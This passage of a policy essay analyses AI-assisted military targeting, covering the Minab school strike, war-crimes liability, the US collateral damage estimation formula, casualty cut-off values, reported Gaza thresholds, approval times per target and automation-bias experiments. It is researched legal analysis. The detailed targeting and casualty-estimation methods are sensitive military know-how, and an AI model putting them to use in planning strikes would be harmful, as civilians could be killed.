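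Good faith is harder to assess because it is unclear whose information counts. The analyst knew about the school in 2019. The DIA also had that information in a sense, but in the wrong place. The officer who approved the target may have seen only "naval facility". Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the analysts' concerns suggest commanders should have known of the risk. That is open to doubt, since people who could not open the unconnected tool did not obviously know about a note stored in it. The bypassed warnings are better evidence that commanders should have known. Officers who dismissed them did not know that the building was a school, but they knew that the file might be wrong. After that, it is hard to call reliance on the file reasonable, at least for a strike that planners had time to check.

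The presumption of civilian status gives little protection here, because it applies only when there is doubt, and the outdated entry removed that doubt by indicating military use. A proportionality assessment would also have gone wrong, because an officer who believed the building was a military facility with few civilians nearby would have expected little civilian harm.

The later missiles raise a separate issue because the law requires constant care to spare civilians throughout an attack. Just Security argues that there could be a further failure of precaution if somebody knew what the first missile had hit, or if the force had programmed all three with no chance to reassess. No public account establishes which of these happened.

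Kumar reports that more than 100 US-based experts in international law declared on April 2 that the strike probably violated the law. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) began examining the evidence on that question further in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

### Why a war crime needs more

A state can violate the law of armed conflict without any individual committing a war crime. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to attack civilian objects intentionally, and its general rule requires intent and knowledge. Just Security concludes that a mistake drawn from a stale database falls well short of that standard, provided that nobody in the chain knew about the school. A military commander can also be responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about, but only if a subordinate committed a crime.

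Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, thinks recklessness might be enough for a war crime. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, and the ICRC takes a similar view of customary law. Scholars disagree about this, and US military law generally requires a deliberate act. After US forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military acknowledged that they had broken its rules of engagement and the law, but denied that the breaches were war crimes because it reserved that label for intentional acts.

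Negligence can still matter as evidence. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can help prove that the attackers accepted the risk of hitting civilians. She thinks the failure at Minab was so apparent that the attackers would find it difficult to deny accepting that risk. Her conclusion seems hasty if the people who approved the strike saw only a file that looked normal, but it is more persuasive against anyone who saw a warning and bypassed it.

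In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. According to AP, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The findings are not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

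In law, an attack that hits the intended building can still be indiscriminate, because the term includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective. The mission's conclusion makes most sense if an attacker who takes too little care to find out whether a building is military cannot claim to have directed the attack at a military objective. Woodcock and Dorsey make a similar argument when they say that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless and not a genuine accident. If courts accepted the argument, the age of a database entry could become evidence in a war crimes case.

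US military law offers a lesser charge, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which can be based on negligence. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it. Just Security considers this the most realistic route. But the charge must be brought against a particular person, and the reported failures include an unlinked tool, a late replacement, a low priority for fixed sites and several incomplete reviews. The officers who chose to bypass the warnings may be the easiest to identify. Article 92 would not apply to civilian analysts, because it covers only people subject to military law.

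### How an old record becomes a new recommendation

Once a site is in the target database, it may not be reviewed again until a commander considers striking it, according to an official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. That makes the review before the attack very important, but software can make it look less necessary.

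Suppose that an analyst entered the fuel depot on the coast in the database in 2016 and that a bus company took over the site in 2020. When the war begins, software reads the 2016 entry, calculates that the missile brigade would soon run out of fuel without the depot, ranks the depot first and proposes a bomb and a squadron for the strike. These calculations would all be correct if the entry were still accurate. The officer receives a recommendation produced that morning, and unless the designers chose to display the date of the entry, nothing on the screen shows that the information identifying the site as a fuel depot is ten years old.

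An analyst's nomination of a target is normally some evidence that a person has looked at the site recently. A software recommendation may appear in the same format and go to the same officers, but it doesn't provide that evidence. The officer has the same legal duty to verify the target in either case, but with a software recommendation loses a reason to believe that somebody else has already done part of the work.

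A single old database entry can also appear in several places. A map may label the site as military, a ranking may give it a high priority, and a language model may call it a depot in a summary. An officer could mistake these for three independent sources that agree, although all of them come from the same entry. Just Security warns that software might in this way give an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

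This kind of error can happen without AI. US forces reportedly relied on an outdated map when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a printed list can be outdated too. Software makes the problem worse mainly by producing more recommendations than people can re-examine, and by combining old and new information on one screen. Woodcock and Dorsey therefore defend friction in the targeting process, because slow steps give people a chance to doubt. Their general argument is convincing, but it is still unproven that Maven reduced anyone's chance to check the school, because the order of events inside Central Command is not public.

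Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify should extend to the software, so that commanders must assess how reliably a system handles intelligence as well as whether each target is lawful. Bo argues more specifically that, because these systems let planners choose their data sources and set warnings about old data, failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty of precaution. The reported events at Minab suggest that configuration isn't enough, because the target-development platform did produce warnings. A setting that blocked a target from moving forward until someone entered the date of a new image would have been harder to ignore.

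### What the military has changed

Central Command has since tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg report from September. It also worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity around targets.

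These changes address the error at Minab quite directly. Checking the target against public maps or the school's website would probably have flagged it, and the new procedures no longer depend on a reviewer becoming suspicious first. Public sources will be less useful for a clinic that opened last month and has no website. Image comparison will also miss a change of use that doesn't alter the outside of a building, such as when displaced families move into an empty barracks.

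Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an officer removes the school from that day's plan, the MIDB entry will still describe the site as a naval facility until somebody changes it. Another headquarters could select the same target from that record a year later. This is close to what happened with the 2019 note, which was correct but stayed in the wrong system.

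More flags also mean more work for a shrinking profession. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counter-terrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. If officers are still allowed to dismiss Maven's new warnings, as they reportedly dismissed the old ones, the improved software will mainly provide a clearer record of the warnings they ignored.

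## Limits on expected civilian deaths

A force with a correct and recent file on a target may still not be free to attack it, because civilians may live next door. The law limits the harm an attacker may expect to cause them but does not set a number. Armed forces have added their own numbers, and software can produce these numbers faster than people can consider them.

### The proportionality rule

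Additional Protocol I, as quoted in *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Whether expected civilian deaths are "excessive" depends on the military advantage expected from the attack, so the same number of deaths can be lawful in one attack and unlawful in another. Two expected deaths might be acceptable in a strike on the missile brigade's only command post but not in a strike on a spare lorry. The advantage must be "concrete and direct", which excludes vague hopes such as eventually weakening the enemy's morale. Lawyers judge the comparison by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided. An attacker who passes this test must still take precautions to reduce the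 harm.

People often confuse the rule with two military tools.

| | Proportionality rule | Collateral damage estimate | Casualty cut-off value |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A legal limit on an attack | A forecast made by a set method | A number in an order |
| Who produces it | States, through treaty and custom | Trained analysts | Political leaders or commanders |
| What it compares | Expected civilian harm with military advantage | Nothing: it covers only the harm | Expected casualties with a fixed number |
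| If the harm is too high | The attack is unlawful | Analysts try another weapon or study the target further | The strike goes to a higher authority or does not go ahead |

A strike below the cut-off value can therefore be unlawful. If the value is five, an officer who expects to kill four civilians to destroy a lorry that the enemy can replace tomorrow is within the limit but probably breaking the law. A strike above the value can still be lawful, because an order may be stricter than the law.

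### How US forces estimate civilian harm

The US method appears in a series of instructions numbered CJCSI 3160.01. The Pentagon has released an older edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which describes five levels of analysis.

At each level, analysts draw a hazard area around the target. Its radius combines the distance at which the weapon can do harm with the distance by which it may miss. If nothing civilian lies inside the area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise it is "high", and analysts move to the next level, where they shrink the area by restricting how the force may attack.

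| Level | Main inputs | Restriction if the result is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | The target's identity, outline and use, imagery of its surroundings, and one radius that covers nearly all conventional US weapons | None |
| 2. Guided weapons in general | A radius for precision-guided weapons as a class | Guided weapons only |
| 3. Choice of weapon | A particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery | That weapon, or in some cases one with a smaller radius |
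| 4. Refined analysis | How builders constructed the nearby buildings | Usually, the weapon must explode underground or inside the target |
| 5. Casualty analysis | Floor area, population density and a casualty factor | The earlier restrictions, and often a time of day |

At the first three levels, "low" means that an unprotected person standing outside the hazard area would have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound, so it does not guarantee safety. Level 4 is based instead on damage to buildings, on the assumption that civilians are indoors.

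Only level 5 produces a number of people. For each building or outdoor site in the hazard area, analysts calculate

expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings that the inner half of the hazard area reaches, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half reaches. Suppose four houses stand near a command post, each with 2,400 square feet of floor, and half of each lies in the outer half of the area. With five people per 1,000 square feet at night, the formula gives 1.2 × 5 × 0.25 = 1.5 casualties per house, or 6 in total. By day, with two people per 1,000 square feet, the total is 2.4, which analysts round up to 3. If the cut-off value is five, the result is "low" with the note "Day attack only".

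The arithmetic can be done without AI, and the radii come largely from weapons tests and physical models. Software could help more with the other inputs, by measuring buildings or estimating how many people are in them. Population density is especially important because an error in it leads directly to an error in the casualty estimate.

The method does not count people who happen to drive or walk past, unless planners can predict their presence. It assumes that weapons work properly, and it excludes secondary explosions, such as stored ammunition set off by a bomb. It also does not count a patient who dies a week later because a strike cut off the hospital's electricity.

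Some of these omissions mattered in Mosul, Iraq, on March 17, 2017, when a US guided bomb killed two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb also set off explosives that the group had planted, and more than 100 civilians died, according to Defense Daily's account of the military's investigation. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians, and the investigating officer said the general would have refused if he had known.

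The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge these limits. They warn analysts never to present a level 5 result as a precise "casualty count", and they let the commander decide whether the harm would be excessive. If the newest image of the area is more than 90 days old, the analyst must also tell the commander about the added risk.

The accuracy of the estimates is harder to establish. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily in 2021 that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile predicted deaths with actual ones. His own team had used old census figures for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally not practical to isolate how well a particular estimation tool reduced casualties. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether the predictions were accurate. Larry Lewis, who had studied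 civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said that comparing forecasts with outcomes was both practical and necessary because the two differed. Lewis has the better argument, because without such comparisons a consistently wrong method could stay in use for years.

### Casualty cut-off values in US doctrine

Numerical limits grew out of a dispute on the first day of the war in Afghanistan, according to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a drone operations cell at the time. He told Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on October 7, 2001, but a military lawyer stopped the attack because the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so a commander could answer such objections with a figure.

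The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30 expected civilian deaths. Later limits depended on the target. Gersten recalled that the limit would be 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander, and for much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets. A commander who expected to exceed the limit had to ask a higher authority. Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and says that Austin always told him to do what he thought best. In that headquarters, the limit seems to have prompted consultation more than it restricted strikes.

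The 2015 instruction still used cut-off values for expected civilian deaths. If the estimate exceeded the value at every possible time of attack, the defence secretary or the president had to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that power. The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018 because, a spokesman told Defense Daily, "we did not find them to be either effective or useful".

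The values are probably still absent from the current edition, but there is little public evidence. That edition dates from July 31, 2024, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) course syllabus for analysts, and its text does not appear to be public. Even with the values removed from the general method, a president or commander can still put a number in the rules of engagement for a particular war, which is where the values always came from.

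### The thresholds reported in Gaza

Accounts of the Gaza war describe much higher limits than the zero that US forces often used. The officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said that in the first weeks after October 7, 2023, the Israeli army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions approved more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. One officer, whom Dorsey quotes, said that forces could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if 20 civilians would die, "even without special permission". He added that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice.

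The New York Times reported a similar figure in its own investigation in December 2024. An order issued on October 7 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and senior commanders sometimes approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. In earlier conflicts, officers could sometimes risk five civilian lives and only rarely ten or more.

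The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that its procedures require a separate assessment of expected harm and military advantage for each target, and that it does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to the *New York Times* that its rules changed after October 7, but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

Both descriptions could be accurate if officers made a real assessment each time and had to ask someone senior when they expected more than 20 civilian deaths. The officers' accounts suggest that many treated 20 as an allowance. Such an allowance would be very hard to defend for junior militants, because killing one low-ranking man at home seldom brings a military advantage large enough to justify 20 civilian deaths.

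The estimates may also have been rough. According to +972 Magazine, software estimated the number of people in a house from the number who lived there before the war and the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, the software counted five people in a house that had ten residents before the war. This method could be right on average but wrong for almost every house, since families tend to leave or stay together. A house that had taken in displaced relatives might contain 20 people.

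### A thousand strikes below the limit

A cut-off value applies to one strike at a time. Suppose that the value is 5 and that planned strikes have an average of 0.8 expected civilian deaths, because many have none and a few have three or four. A hundred strikes then imply 80 deaths and a thousand imply 800, although no strike has reached the limit. In general, for *n* strikes with an average of *m* expected deaths,

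total expected deaths = *n* × *m*

The cut-off limits the deaths expected in any one strike, but not the number of strikes, *n*. When analysts developed each target by hand, the size of the staff limited *n*, so nobody needed a rule for it. Software that nominates targets faster removes that limit without changing the cut-off.

Proportionality does not limit total civilian deaths either, since lawyers generally apply it to each attack separately. A campaign isn't unlawful merely because it is large, and judging a thousand strikes one at a time is reasonable if their military advantages add up. Often they don't, because killing the nine-hundredth junior fighter may change little on the battlefield, while the bystanders' deaths count as much as the first ones did. An officer who assesses that strike alone has no reason to notice that its advantage is smaller than that of earlier strikes.

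A force could instead limit the total. The New York Times reported that Israel issued an order on October 8, 2023, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in all. The high command withdrew it two days later. Michael Schmitt, a law professor whom the newspaper consulted, pointed out the risk that officers would treat such a figure as a quota to fill. A total could be more useful as a trigger for review. At 200 expected deaths, for example, the commander would have to ask what the campaign had achieved and whether the remaining targets were worth more civilian deaths.

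Totals are also the best way to test the estimates. If analysts forecast 0.8 deaths for a strike and two people die, that is little evidence against their method, but if they forecast 800 deaths over a thousand strikes and investigators find 1,600, the method is almost certainly wrong.

### Victims who are missing from the estimate

An estimate counts civilians near the target, on the assumption that the target itself is lawful. If it isn't, the estimate omits the people the force meant to attack, who are victims too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require positive identification as the first step of level 1, and the process stops without it. According to a footnote in their instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If that is still true, the estimate officers see before a strike does not account for the most common cause of collateral damage.

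Minab is the clearest example. The US table of population densities has a row for schools, so a school listed separately from the naval base would have raised the estimate of civilian deaths, but one recorded as part of the base would not.

For strikes on individuals, an estimate of bystander deaths omits the chance that the target is himself a civilian. Suppose a force attacks 1,000 men at home, 90 per cent of them are fighters, and the staff correctly expect two bystanders to die in each attack. The estimates add up to 2,000 civilian deaths, but the true figure is 2,100 because 100 of the men were civilians. The larger error is to assume a military advantage from all 1,000 attacks. In 100 of them there was no fighter to kill, so no military advantage justified the deaths of 200 bystanders, even though each attack looked proportionate on paper.

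The estimate can also change when the facts don't, because it depends on who is classified as a civilian. The lawyer counted all four people around Mullah Omar as civilians, while Gersten counted none of them. Software that labels the men near a target as probable fighters would also lower the estimate, and it could bring a strike below the cut-off value without anyone discussing what those men were doing there.

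### Whether numbers displace judgement

Dorsey argues that cut-off values turned a legal judgement into arithmetic, and that AI will take this further. The law requires a commander to weigh things that have no common measure, in circumstances that differ every time. A cut-off value replaces part of that task with a number chosen beforehand, and an officer whose estimate falls below it may feel the question is already settled. Software produces many estimates quickly, so there are more such decisions and less time for each.

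Software that forecasts civilian deaths could affect a commander's judgment in several ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. If the software forecasts three deaths and a later report suggests that a wedding is taking place next door, the commander may raise the figure to five when 30 would be more realistic. Commanders who regularly follow the software may also lose the skill of judging for themselves.

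Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Dorsey cites, describes the problem as a loss of human agency, meaning people's role in interpreting and applying the law. She distinguishes software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate from software that only provides information for the decision. She considers the first kind unfit for the purpose because it would compare an attack with patterns in past data, while the law requires reasons specific to the attack and the campaign. The second kind can still shape the commander's reasoning if its information is unreliable, biased or impossible to trace to a source.

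This distinction is useful because the objection is much stronger against a program that gives a verdict than against one that counts houses. Both arguments explain convincingly how numbers could displace judgement, but their evidence is weak because neither compares commanders who had estimates with commanders who did not. The officer who said that proportionality did not exist was describing a very permissive limit, and a limit of zero would not have had that effect.

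Estimates of civilian deaths and limits on them also predate current software. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) replaced a manual from 2007, and commanders were using numerical limits by 2003. This history is consistent with Dorsey's argument, since she describes AI as the next step in a longer trend, but it suggests that banning AI in estimation would leave most of what she criticises in place.

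A stronger reply is that unaided judgement varies a great deal. The report written for the UN tribunal after NATO's 1999 bombing campaign says that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander are unlikely to give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury, and that commanders with different training would probably also disagree in close cases. If so, whether civilians survive may depend on which officer is on duty. A shared method at least gives officers the same starting forecast and leaves a record that others can examine later.

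Some advocates for civilians defended cut-off values for similar reasons. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that the values made people discuss what harm was acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. Gersten disliked the values because he thought they took the judgment of proportionality away from the commander. Dorsey makes nearly the same criticism, but she objects that the values let officers proceed too easily, while Gersten objected that they held him back. David Deptula, a retired general, thought that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law required and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

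These positions are easier to reconcile if a number can stop or delay a strike but never justify one. An officer would have to ask for permission when the expected deaths exceeded the limit. Even below the limit, the officer would have to write down what the strike would achieve and why that was worth the expected deaths. The level of the limit would also matter, because a limit of 20 stops or delays very few strikes.

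Software could do the most good by improving information on where civilians are. Garlasco told Defense Daily that he had worked with a university on tools that combined mobile phone data to show when people were in an area. Such data would have been much better than an old census. But phone data is a poor guide to how many small children are in a house, and a power cut could make a crowded district look empty.

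The Pentagon had started to build this kind of knowledge into its planning. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, months before the war with Iran. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed since then, which is plausible but can no longer be tested. In August 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that the Pentagon might restore part of it, after US forces had killed hundreds of non-combatants.

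## Who approves a strike, and what approval requires

Engagement authority is the power to approve a strike, and it is held by a named rank or post. Every strike needs this approval, and a strike expected to kill more civilians than the cut-off value goes to a higher authority. When software has proposed the target, the approver may have very little time to find out why.

### Why the authority sits at a given rank

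For planned air strikes, the overall commander approves the day's missions. The air commander then passes engagement authority to the crews flying them, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Targets that turn up during the day need separate approval. The overall commander can delegate the power to approve them to the air commander, who can pass it to the officer running current operations in the air headquarters. The general advice is to give this power to the command post that has the best information and can talk directly to the crew.

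Rules of engagement can move some decisions back up the chain of command by requiring a higher approver for urgent targets, for attacks likely to cause heavy civilian harm, or for whole classes of object such as bridges and factories. A power grid that supplies both an airbase and a city may need a more senior approver because its loss would harm the city. Certain sensitive targets may need approval from someone above the commander of the operation. In the coastal campaign, the officer running current operations might approve a strike on a launcher in open country, while the commander decides whether to strike the port's electricity supply.

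A general knows what the campaign needs and how much political damage a mistake would do, while a crew overhead may be able to see children at the target. Requiring a general's approval also limits the number of strikes, even if nobody intended that, because a general has time for only so many decisions in a day. Letting forty captains approve strikes removes that limit, much as faster software removed the limit on target nominations.

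Militaries are currently under pressure to delegate strike approval. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) recommends changing how authority is delegated so that forces can strike quickly and at scale, with robust legal safeguards, and the Trump administration has lowered some US approval levels since 2025. The US Air Force released a new edition of its targeting doctrine on May 1, 2026. The summary of changes in its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists new requirements on civilian harm and revisions to dynamic targeting, but does not mention who may approve a strike.

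### What each person checks

An approver normally relies on an intelligence officer for the facts and on a legal adviser, called a judge advocate in the US forces, for the law.

| | Main question | What the person checks | What the person usually takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer | Is the target what the file describes, and is it there now? | Sources and their dates, imagery, coordinates, positive identification | That the databases and sensors are sound |
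| Legal adviser | Would the strike be lawful and within the rules of engagement? | The target's legal category, protected status, proportionality, the required approval level | The intelligence officer's facts |
| Approver | Is the strike worth its risks, and may I order it? | The commander's aims, expected civilian harm, alternatives, the limits of the approver's own authority | The conclusions of the other two |

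In US doctrine, commanders and operators make the final decision and legal advisers only advise them, so an approver can't defend a bad strike simply by pointing out that a lawyer cleared it.

As the last column suggests, one false entry in a file can get past three people who each do their job properly, especially if they all read it from the same screen. The US Air Force advises commanders to consider carrying out the steps of dynamic targeting at the same time instead of one after another. This saves minutes, but a lawyer may then advise on an identification that the intelligence officer has not finished.

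### Forty-five seconds, twenty seconds, seven minutes

The journalist Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that a US Army targeting specialist estimated he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact", according to The Cove.

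Other figures describe whole headquarters. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Nobody has published the number of approvers. If there were ten, each working twelve hours, they had

10 × 12 × 60 = 7,200 minutes for 1,000 targets, or 7.2 minutes each

Language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026). The Army also aims to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, as Army Times reported in *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

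| Pace | Time for each target or decision |
|---|---|
| 30 an hour, one person without Maven | 2 minutes |
| 80 an hour, one person with Maven | 45 seconds |
| Lavender, as one officer described it | About 20 seconds |
| 1,000 a day, ten approvers working twelve hours | 7.2 minutes |
| 5,000 a day, the same ten approvers | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions an hour, shared among 20 soldiers | 72 seconds |

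These rates do not all measure the same act. According to a text reposted on longform.social, Manson has also described an artillery targeter clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little information about why the software had flagged them. That sounds like confirming candidates for further work, a much smaller step than ordering an attack. Woodcock and Dorsey describe the military's ambition as generating 1,000 targets an hour, but a "tactical decision" could also mean moving a gun or holding fire.

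In 20 seconds, an officer can look at a name and listen to enough of a recording to tell a man's voice from a woman's. In 45 seconds, the officer could read the target's description, look at one image and its date, and note the harm estimate. In seven minutes, the officer could compare two images, read the legal note and ask an analyst one question, but could not repeat the analyst's work. If comparing a site's recent imagery with its file takes half an hour, somebody has to do it before the target reaches the approver.

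Whether 45 seconds is enough to review a target depends on how much checking came before. Planning for a day of air strikes normally begins about 72 hours ahead, and the file behind a fixed target may be years old. The staff may already have vetted and validated the target and estimated the civilian harm, a step that the US Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026) treats as part of target development. In that case, 45 seconds could be enough to confirm that nothing has changed, but it may be most of the human review for a vehicle that software found ten minutes ago.

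An approval rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the targets were new. No public figure exists for Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours and that Grok, xAI's language model, generated 2,000 of them. If "generated" means that nobody had listed those sites before, two in five targets had no long history of human checking. It could also mean that Grok picked them from existing lists.

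### The case that speed costs nothing

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The strongest support for this comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director. He said that before such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cukor was speaking about analysts, but if approvers divided their time the same way, they spent less than four seconds of the old two minutes per target on analysis. Forty-five seconds with the evidence already on the screen would then be a large improvement.

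The argument has merit because gathering printouts from separate terminals doesn't protect anyone, but it depends on staff using the saved time to think. A headquarters that can process targets faster may instead process more of them, and the figures from Iran suggest that this happened.

CSIS also cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This is impressive evidence of productivity but weak evidence of good judgement, because CSIS gives no error rate for either cell. An exercise also can't reproduce a city where families have moved since the last census. Many of the 2,000 staff were presumably moving data around, but some could have noticed that a building had become a school.

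### What makes an approval a judgement

Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Two years earlier, Nadibaidze and colleagues had expressed the same worry that people remain the formal decision-makers but may not apply enough critical thinking. An approval is a judgement only if a different answer was possible and the approver had some means of reaching it.

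One requirement for approval is information about both the AI system and the target. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, lists what a commander should know before relying on AI to choose targets, including how well the system distinguishes military from civilian objects, how often its data are updated, how it weighs new data against old, and how strongly it is biased towards leaving doubtful targets alone. Officers cannot learn this in 45 seconds, so they need it before their shift begins, and they need an update when a supplier changes the model. They also need information about the target itself, such as the evidence behind the recommendation and its date.

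Review time also matters, but a minimum would be a poor rule by itself because it doesn't ensure attention. An alert officer can spot a playground in five seconds, while a bored one might miss it in ten minutes. The better test is whether the approver can pause the process when something looks wrong. Few officers will ask for another image if the delay means losing the target and lost targets count against the unit.

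The authority to refuse a strike can be hard to use under time pressure. Assaad and Dorsey want safeguards to ensure that people keep the authority to override or question recommendations, particularly when time is short. An article in The Cove imagines an Australian commander who receives a target from an ally's model at 2:47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94 and ninety seconds to decide. The legal adviser has thirty seconds. The article proposes five questions for the adviser, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and whether Australian rules allow the strike whatever the ally's standard. The questions are good, but the adviser would have only six seconds for each. The article ends by reminding officers, "You can say no." If the adviser needs more time, refusing may be the commander's only reasonable option.

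Approvers also need a reason to doubt the recommendations they receive, because someone who has accepted 200 correct ones in a row will not look very hard at the next. Designers can help by showing the evidence against a target beside the evidence for it. A headquarters can test its approvers by mixing known mistakes into the queue during an exercise. If 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are false and an officer rejects only two of those 50, the officer's review adds almost no protection against error. The rejection rate in real operations is harder to interpret, because a low rate may mean that approvers are careless or that earlier checks worked.

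### Experiments on reliance

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads people to follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it. Two experiments published in 2024, before the reported use of language models in the Iran campaign, tested how people respond to advice in military settings.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answer. The researchers varied how they described the adviser's competence and testing. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-reliance, and the effect levelled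 off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser also affected how much people relied on it.

A two-hour introductory course could therefore move an officer from healthy suspicion to trusting software too much. But the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it doesn't show how a course would affect any one person.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave them advice, which they did not know was random, and they could change their decision. When the advice contradicted their decision, they usually reversed it, and did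 so in about two-thirds of cases in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent afterwards, which is no better than chance.

People in the experiments had little to go on except a fading memory, and it is sensible to defer to a second opinion when you are unsure and have no reason to think the adviser is worthless. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer to machines more than to colleagues. They do show that having a person involved gives little protection when that person has no evidence of their own to recheck. An approver who sees only a one-line summary and a score is in much the same position.

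The participants in both studies were mostly members of the public or students, who are only rough stand-ins for officers. Officers should be more careful because they have training, can consult colleagues, and know that people may die and that an inquiry may follow. But they also work under orders, sometimes without sleep, with equipment that their own institution has told them to trust. Peter Layton, whom The Cove cites, thinks AI also encourages an "action bias", a preference for doing something over waiting, which a survey at home would hardly capture. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the danger exists, but they give little indication of its size in a headquarters. A trial with serving officers, at 30 and then 80 targets an hour and with false targets in the queue, would be far more informative.

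### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge an attacker's decisions against those of a reasonable commander. In its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tested proportionality by asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test allows for honest mistakes and leaves commanders a good deal of discretion.

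Woodcock and Dorsey worry that machine speed will change the test without any change to the treaty. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what commanders normally do. If most headquarters come to approve a target in under a minute, an officer who does the same will look normal, and lawyers may gradually accept fewer checks as feasible and more civilian deaths as unavoidable.

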